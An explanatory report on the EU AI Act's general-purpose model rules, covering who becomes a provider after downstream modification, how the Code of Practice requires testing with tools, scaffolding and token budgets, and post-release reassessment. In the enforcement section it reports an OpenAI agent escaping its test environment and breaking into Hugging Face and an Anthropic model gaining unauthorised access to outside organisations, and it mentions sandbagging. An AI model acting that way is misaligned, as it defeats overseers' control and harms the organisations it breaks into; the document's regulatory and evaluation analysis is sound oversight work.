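# Downstream model modification under the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules

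## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and whom they bind

Downstream modification occurs when someone other than an AI model's developer changes the model after its release. In the European Union, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out who is responsible for the risks of such a change. It has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose AI models inside those products. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

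Chapter V puts its duties on a model's provider. But several parties often handle a model before anyone uses it, and the Act does not specify when someone who modifies another party's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), hereafter "the Guidelines", set out its own answer.

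### One model, four companies

In a hypothetical example, a developer in California trains a language model and offers it in Europe. A firm in Lyon adapts it to insurance law. A company in Munich builds the adapted model into a program that handles claims, and an insurer in Madrid uses the program.

The Californian developer is the provider. Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. The provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the Union must normally appoint a representative inside it. A developer places a model on the market by offering it as a download, in a phone app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The European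 Commission also counts a model used only inside the company, if the company relies on it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A website that only hosts a model for its developer does not become the provider.

The Lyon firm is a downstream modifier. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which include its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here insurance contracts and court rulings, and so changes the weights. It can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission considers that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that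 the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

It can be unclear who modified a model when its developer lets customers fine-tune it through an API. The customer sends examples, but the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and adds in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor.

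The Munich company does not change the model's weights. It writes scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes or act in several steps. It also gives the model tool access, the ability to call other programs, here a customer database and a payment system, so a model that could only produce text can now move money. The company is a downstream provider and has to meet the Act's rules for AI systems, which are separate from the rules for models. The Californian developer remains responsible for the original model. However, if the developer had clearly and unequivocally ruled out any use in the EU, and the Munich company had obtained the model abroad and built it into a European product anyway, the Munich company would count as the model's provider.

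The Madrid insurer is a deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system in the course of its work. Chapter V imposes no duties on the insurer.

If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, the Lyon firm can alter its own copy on its own machines, and the developer can neither see nor undo the change. The Act reduces the documentation required for some open-source releases, but not for models with systemic risk.

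### Two tiers of duty

How much a provider owes depends on what the model can do, and the usual stand-in for that is the amount of arithmetic that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to 10^23 FLOP. A model a hundred times larger, with the same text, comes to 10^25.

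The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe. The Act itself sets the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and such a model is classified as having systemic risk.

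Article 53 applies to providers in both tiers. It requires them to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
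- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Munich company depends on the second item. The Lyon firm's position is weaker because the duty is owed to "providers of AI systems", and a firm that only fine-tunes a model and passes it on is not obviously one of them.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread along the chain from developer to user. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's announcement, gives as examples cyberattacks, the manipulation of people,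 loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not belong among the most advanced, but it may not argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's obligations under Article 55. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

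The Article 55 duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission interprets as starting with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same lifecycle and falls under the same continuing assessment. Changes made by other parties are treated separately.

### Which texts bind

Only the Act is law, and its duties come from its articles. Courts use its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front, to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. This matters for modification because the passages the Commission relies on are recitals. Recital 97 mentions that models may be fine-tuned into new models, and Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification.

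The test for when those duties arise comes from the European Commission's Guidelines, which do not bind providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the Guidelines, so a company that disregards them takes a real risk. But the Commission acknowledges in the same document that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could find the one-third test too strict or too lax.

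The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary and has three chapters, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters turn Article 53 into concrete steps. A signatory fills in a standard documentation form, keeps it for at least ten years, and answers downstream providers within 14 days unless it has good reasons for delay. The Safety and Security chapter, which covers Article 55, requires signatories to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before each release.

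A provider that follows the Code can cite it as evidence of compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate in August 2025. The Commission focuses on whether such a provider keeps to the Code, and may treat the commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Following the Code does not give a provider legal immunity, and the Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that should eventually replace the Code.

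The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the full Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short explainer about the August 2026 change, states only that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories, but that figure seems to belong to a different code, on the labelling of AI-generated content.

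A company that does not sign the Code has the same obligations under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about modifications over the model's lifetime. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses the Code's benefits for that chapter only.

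### What had changed by December 2026

The only notable amendment is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Model providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 had already applied for almost a year when the amendment entered into force. An independent legal guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so these duties still apply.

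Two changes do affect the chain. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. In the example, that would cover a claims program from the Californian developer but not the one from Munich. The other change is to Article 25. Its new wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system and whoever supplies it with an AI model to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the maker will get.

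The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be unrevised, since the Commission's download page still offered the July 2025 text in May 2026. There is also no sign of a new version of the Code or of a change to the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission has the power to adjust.

### Enforcement and the first requests

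Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models on the market by then. The Commission could not penalise anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

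An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the details of model access. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can provisionally keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

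The AI Office first used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal letters to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers before the AI Office, describes supervision up to that point as very cooperative. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions to the most advanced developers concerned protection against model theft, access for external evaluators, and monitoring of use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not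 list modification by third parties among the topics, though monitoring of use is closely related.

Two incidents in the summer prompted the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through tools, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices since. It also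 asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can check the answers. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the heaviest obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that supervising general-purpose models will require at least 160 staff by 2030.

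The incidents have also started a dispute about whether the Act covers testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model partly supports them, because it excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. The Commission, however, holds that a model's lifecycle and the duty to assess its risks both begin at pre-training. The lawyers' argument looks weaker for a model that was already on the market when the test went wrong. The Court of Justice may have to decide the question for unreleased models.

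## Testing a model with the tools, software and fine-tuning others may add

Developers have to test a model before release, but other companies later decide what to connect it to. A model that does little harm in a chat window may be able to break into a network once someone gives it a terminal and enough time. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires signatories to test more than the model on its own, but not everything that others might build with it.

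Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, the signatory identifies the model's risks, writes scenarios in which they could cause harm, evaluates the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. The evaluations behind this decision have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter, which don't apply to quick automated tests during development.

### The recital and the two minimum requirements

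Like the Act, the chapter opens with recitals. Under recital (b), the chapter concerns models and not the systems that contain them, but risk assessment should still take into account, "as reasonably foreseeable", how the surrounding system is built, what other software the model may become part of, and how much computing power it will have for inference. Inference means running a finished model, and more computing power at this stage lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts. All three factors can change what the model does in practice, for example by making its safeguards less effective.

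Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires signatories to test models with at least state-of-the-art techniques. These must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, when a test misses abilities that the model has, and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The appendix lists test-time compute (inference compute during a test), rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples, so a signatory does not have to use every technique in every evaluation. But the glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve.

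Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. If the scenario is a criminal group attacking hospitals, they need to test the model with the kind of software and effort that such a group could bring. The appendix does not specify how capable these actors are. In the context of protecting model weights, the glossary describes one type of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. Evaluators may have much less time. The Code's guide figure for most risks and methods is at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse an evaluation. However, evaluators have some advantages, including access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, if one exists.

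The appendix also requires evaluators to match the model's expected use context, for instance by using equivalent scaffolding or tool access. A signatory judges this context from integrations planned or considered for the model. It also looks at integrations currently used with similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

A similar model can come from another company, because the glossary's definition includes any general-purpose model that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A competitor's coding agent can therefore determine how a developer has to test its own model. The developer cannot easily avoid knowing about such products, because Measure 3.1 requires it to gather information beyond its own model and suggests market analyses as one method.

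The word "model" is also broad. According to the glossary, one model can have many versions, including ones with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards for different purposes. In risk assessment, the word normally refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. A developer therefore cannot test the plain chat version and ignore the one with a terminal. It is unclear from the glossary whether a version made by another company counts. A developer can hardly test a version it has never seen, so in practice the answer probably depends on the expected-use requirement.

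Tools also matter before any evaluation starts, when a signatory identifies systemic risks. It has to analyse where those risks come from, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to tools (including other AI models), computing power and physical systems among these sources. If a cyberattack scenario is only plausible when the model has a terminal, the developer has good reason to include the terminal in the scenario and then test with it.

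### A set-up that nobody has planned or used

The choice of test set-ups depends on the two narrower requirements. Appendix 3.2 does not use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", though the phrase appears elsewhere in the operative text, for example where a signatory must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release would no longer hold.

Suppose engineers can see that better memory software would let a model work alone for a week instead of a day. Nobody has planned such software for the new model, and nobody uses it with a similar one. Recital (b) suggests that the developer should take such software into account, but the expected-use requirement does not cover it.

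Evaluators might still have to include the set-up. If a misuse actor in one of the scenarios could write the necessary software, the evaluators have to match that ability, whether or not any legitimate company has plans for the software. The AI Office could also argue that the two requirements are only minimums and that the general duty to minimise under-elicitation goes further. Recital (i) would support that argument, because it calls for all measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Still, a signatory that had met both minimums and recorded its reasoning would have a good defence, since the drafters put foreseeability in the recital and chose more specific words for the rule.

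They seem to have made that choice late. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) committed signatories to analyse risks with regard to the model's affordances and the context in which it "may" be marketed or used, which is looser than an "expected" context. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the same draft when it wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for a fictional developer. The framework's section on elicitation aims for "the upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities". This suggests that foreseeability was once part of the testing rule, although METR may have chosen the words itself. The framework already includes the duty to match misuse actors. Its list of elicitation aims has no equivalent of the expected-use requirement, but the framework covers "representative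 model evaluations" under a separate heading.

The final wording is easier to apply because a developer can list its own plans and the products it knows about, whereas people can disagree about what was foreseeable. But the rule works least well for new kinds of scaffolding, when there are no existing products to copy.

### Example: a text model released through an API

The Californian developer from the earlier example is about to release a text-only model. Customers will use it through an API and can connect their own tools. The developer will not release the weights or offer fine-tuning. It plans to sell a coding agent based on the model, and it knows that other companies have connected similar models to web browsers. In one of its risk scenarios, a criminal group with skilled programmers attacks company networks.

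| Set-up | Matching misuse actors | Matching expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a terminal | Included: the group can build or download one | Included: the developer plans to sell one |
| Web browsing | Included: the group can connect a browser through the API | Included: similar models have it, and the developer cannot exclude it |
| Long context, with software that summarises earlier work | Included if the group could afford long runs | Included if planned, or known from similar models |
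| Added vision | Included if a separate program describes images to the model and the scenario needs it; left out if it requires new weights | Left out unless planned, or known from similar text models |
| Fine-tune on a special field, such as attack code | Left out while the group has neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service | Left out unless the developer plans to make or offer one |

The coding agent and the browser are easy cases, but customers will often use them together. An agent that can look up a newly published software flaw and then write code to exploit it may succeed where either set-up alone fails. A developer that expects customers to combine the two should test them together.

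Vision is a harder case. A competitor's model trained on images is arguably not "similar" to a text model, since its capabilities differ, so its image features would not oblige the text model's developer to test vision. But a customer can have a second AI model describe an image and send the description to the text model. The Code treats access to other AI models as access to a tool, so this setup counts as a tool integration. If the developer knows that companies do this with similar text models, it has to include the setup in its testing.

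The developer does not have to fine-tune its model to imitate a customer's specialised version that nobody can yet make. It may still need to fine-tune its own copy for other purposes, such as to stop the model refusing test questions, because fine-tuning is one of the elicitation techniques in Appendix 3.2. If the developer later opens a fine-tuning service, the last row of the table changes. Adversarial fine-tuning becomes an important test before the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

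### How much tools, scaffolding and compute change scores

Recent measurements suggest that the choice of set-up can greatly affect a model's performance, though the effect depends heavily on the task.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. When a run became too long for the model's context window, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it received feedback after each answer, either whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, a partial score. In the other half,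 it received no feedback. The researchers compared the usual budget for each benchmark with their own, much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
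| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied by about 10 or 11 points in either direction, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

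Cyberattacks are closer to what the Code is concerned with, and there the models kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues used existing data on ten models and 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. To check whether a model had reached its limit, they calculated its rate of improvement at the end of the budget:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

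The resulting rate is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the trend continued. For example, a model that solves 40% of the exercises with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a rate of about 10. A rate below 1 counted as weak growth. All ten models were above 1, so even the tests with 50 million tokens had not shown the most they could do. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

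Newer models also gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A developer that keeps the same token limit for every model could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. The researchers add that small budgets are informative too, because they show what an attacker with little money could do. This fits the Code's requirement, because the right budget depends on the misuse actor in the scenario.

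The study's scoring method makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct. On most benchmarks, the success rate fell when they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback. The method seems reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but it is less suitable for questions whose answers the user cannot check.

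Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold instead. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models on 139 of the tasks, three times each, with three scaffolds:

- a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
- a team of three roles, all played by the same model, that plan, act and review;
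- a two-step design that first writes a plan and then carries it out.

On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and the worst scaffold was 14 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, and 28 points after Starace excluded runs that a software fault had spoiled. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the data did not support this. The best scaffold also differed between models. On the harder tasks, the three-role team beat the simple loop only for Anthropic's models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the two-step design.

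Some of the difference between the scaffolds' results may come from their tools, because the simple loop used a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. This matters little for a developer following the Code, since Appendix 3.2 covers both scaffolds and tools. The study also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which many real users would leave on.

Earlier studies that Starace summarises reached similar results, with one exception. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and found that the ranking of models stayed stable while their absolute scores became harder to predict. This is a problem for the Code, because its risk tiers depend on what a model can do, not how it ranks against other models. The exception is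 Gringras (2026), who tested how safely six models behaved, not how capable they were, and found that scaffolds made little difference when the question format stayed the same.

The effect of a better scaffold is hard to separate from the effect of a larger token budget. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds on game-like puzzles, including one that makes the agent stop and report any difficulty before continuing. On one of the two puzzle sets, ranking the scaffolds by average score gave the same order as ranking them by tokens used. The extra computation may have raised the scores, but the agents may also have used more tokens because solving more levels left them with more to do. In either case, a developer that tests an elaborate scaffold with a small token limit could miss most of its effect.

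### The safety margin and the Model Report

Since no set of tests will cover every set-up, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards.

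For most risks, the decision depends on tiers that the signatory defines by measurable capabilities. Suppose a developer sets a tier at completing 50% of a list of attack tasks, and its model completes 35%. With a margin of 10 points, the developer would treat the model as if it completed 45%, and release it. A better scaffold that added 14 points would bring the real figure to 49%, just below the tier, while one that added 28 would bring it to 63%, well above the tier. Starace's figures come from office-type tasks and may not apply to cyberattacks, but they suggest that a margin of a few points would be too small when a developer has tried only one scaffold.

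The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure. METR suggests in its sample framework that developers express margins as percentages where they can calibrate them against earlier evaluations, and otherwise rely on expert judgement and greater elicitation effort. The second option may be more common for now, because few developers have a long record of comparing their test results with what users later achieved.

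The developer explains all this in the Model Report, which under Measure 7.3 has to set out the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. The report describes how the evaluators elicited the model and compares the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. It contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see, for example, whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because it ran out of tokens. The Code does not require the developer to list the set-ups it considered and left out, but a careful explanation of its assumptions would come close to such a list. It would also help to show when a new integration calls for an update after release.

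### What developers have published about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies have reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The comparison table dates from November 2025, so it covers models that newer ones have since replaced.

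Anthropic gave the most detail about its testing, which covered Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used flexible token limits, tools such as a terminal and a code editor, and scaffolding that automatically summarised earlier work. In tests on biological and other weapons, it also used helpful-only versions of the model and rewrote its prompts after studying the model's failures. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolding and tools for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 to 50 attempts per cybersecurity task. In its tests of AI research ability, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at hacking exercises. It also mentioned special training, scaffolding and prompting, but did not say which evaluations used them.

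The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for at least four of the other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Of these, xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter and Meta has not.

The three detailed accounts suggest that these companies already used most of the techniques the Code lists. They contain less about the two minimum requirements, and the table doesn't show which misuse actors the evaluators tried to match or how the companies chose which customers' products to imitate. The Model Reports may be more specific, but signatories send those to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

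Outside testers can make up for some of this. The Code requires independent external evaluations unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory has searched properly and failed to find qualified evaluators. What these evaluators can find depends on their access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final candidates for release. The access included versions without safety filters and versions without training to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with only the filtered public version could not have told whether the model lacked an ability or its safeguards were blocking it.

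### Where testing can stop

One objection to this kind of testing is that the number of possible set-ups has no clear limit. Five tools that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. Adding three scaffolds and four token budgets makes 384, before anyone varies the prompts or fine-tunes the model. Testing each combination also takes a lot of compute. The limits in the study by McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to about 55 billion tokens per model on the five main benchmarks, with only one scaffold. Good scaffolds also take time to build. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two of the models in one of its studies.

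Developers also lack information. A company that sells access through an API receives its customers' requests but may not know what product they come from or what happens to the answers. Industry groups raised more general complaints about the third draft of the Code. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on an industry policy site, called for a text that was "clear, practical, and proportionate". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that overly complex provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. This concern partly applies to elicitation, because testing hundreds of combinations takes staff time that could be spent fixing safeguards.

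The main reply is that the Code asks for proportionate effort. Recital (c) ties the degree of scrutiny to the level of systemic risk and lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The European Commission's third draft spelled out that measures should be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, and stricter where the risks are higher or where severe harm is uncertain. A developer can therefore start from its risk scenarios and ignore set-ups that do not affect them. For example, connecting a model to a calendar adds little to the risk of a chemical attack. The developer can also skip most of the work for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed.

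Another way to save effort is to test only the most powerful set-up, with every relevant tool and a large token budget. If the model stays well below the risk tier, weaker set-ups should also be safe. This is probably the best approach available, but it assumes that the developer knows which set-up is the most powerful. Starace's results show that this can vary between models, and more tools or longer runs can sometimes make a model perform worse. Testing several quite different scaffolds with a large budget seems a better use of resources than testing small variations on one.

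According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that information about real use can complement tests done before release. It therefore does not seem to expect those tests to settle every question. A developer can more easily justify not testing an unlikely set-up if it can notice when someone builds it.

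Proportionality also depends on who has to do the work. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. Several months of elicitation is a modest expense for a company with thousands of employees and its own data centres. A smaller developer with a model well behind the frontier would have to meet the same two minimums, although the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their Model Reports.

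## What the original provider must reassess after release

A provider must keep assessing systemic risk for as long as its model is on the market, and few models stay the same for that long. The provider trains the model further, gives it tools and releases cheaper versions, while customers and researchers build things around it that the provider did not plan. Under the Code, the provider must assess its own changes before it releases them, but it can respond to other people's changes within a reasonable time after it learns of them.

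### One model from pre-training to retirement

The duty applies to a model, so a provider needs to know whether an update is still the old model or a new one. The European Commission admits in the Guidelines that this is hard to determine, because developers derive models from one another. They distil a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, quantise it by storing each weight with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, and merge the weights of several models into one.

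This is why the Commission counts as one model everything that the provider, or someone acting for it, develops from the same large pre-training run, whether before or after release.

Suppose the Californian developer releases a model in January, a quantised version in March and a version with better coding skills in June. In the Commission's view, these are all one model, and the developer has to keep one set of documentation up to date. It cannot ignore what it has learned about the January version when it releases the June one. Training compute also adds up across the lifecycle, so a provider that expects to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to keep counting, because later training can take the model over it.

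Distillation remains a difficult case. If the developer shrinks an existing model, the result clearly stems from the same pre-training run. If the developer trains a small model from scratch and uses the large one only to write some of the training text, the small model has its own pre-training run, and whether it counts as a separate model is debatable.

### Lighter checks and monitoring

Between full assessments, which take weeks, Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in their frameworks. The European Commission's Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do). If a lighter evaluation finds something worrying, the signatory must look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

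METR's sample framework lists concrete triggers for reassessment, including each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), each phase of post-training, and the moment before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. METR wrote the list for the development phase, but most of it would also work after release. But nearly all the triggers are events inside the company. Only one, a new capability on a benchmark, might be set off when an outsider publishes better agent software. A provider that wants to detect the effect of such software could add a time-based trigger, for instance by rerunning its main tests every two months with the best publicly available agent software.

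Otherwise it depends on post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5, which lasts until the provider takes the model off the market. The Code lists eleven example methods, which a signatory must consider but does not have to use in full. Some bring information to the provider, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws. Others require the provider to search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. A provider that sells its own products containing the model must also monitor the model in those products.

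Unless the model qualifies for the exemption described below, the provider must give independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning text that both versions produce before answering. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These evaluators may provide the best early warning of new scaffolding, since they can try it on a version that does not refuse.

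### When the Model Report has to change

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition that the provider itself named in the report as one that would defeat the justification has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute;
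- people's use of the model, or its integrations into AI systems, have changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments, such as better evaluation methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The word "materially" gives the provider a lot of discretion. A provider with a wide safety margin could argue that a new tool has changed the model without undermining the justification. The Code's wording weakens that argument, because it gives a material change in affordances as an example of sufficient grounds, but the provider can still dispute whether the change was material.

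To update the document, the provider has to repeat the full assessment, reusing any parts that are still valid, and add a changelog.

The deadline depends on what prompts the reassessment. If the provider deliberately changes the model and makes the change available on the market, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before that release. The Code does not specify whose deliberate changes it means, but only the provider can assess a change before release, so the rule must refer to the provider's own changes. In all other cases, the provider should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for reassessment.

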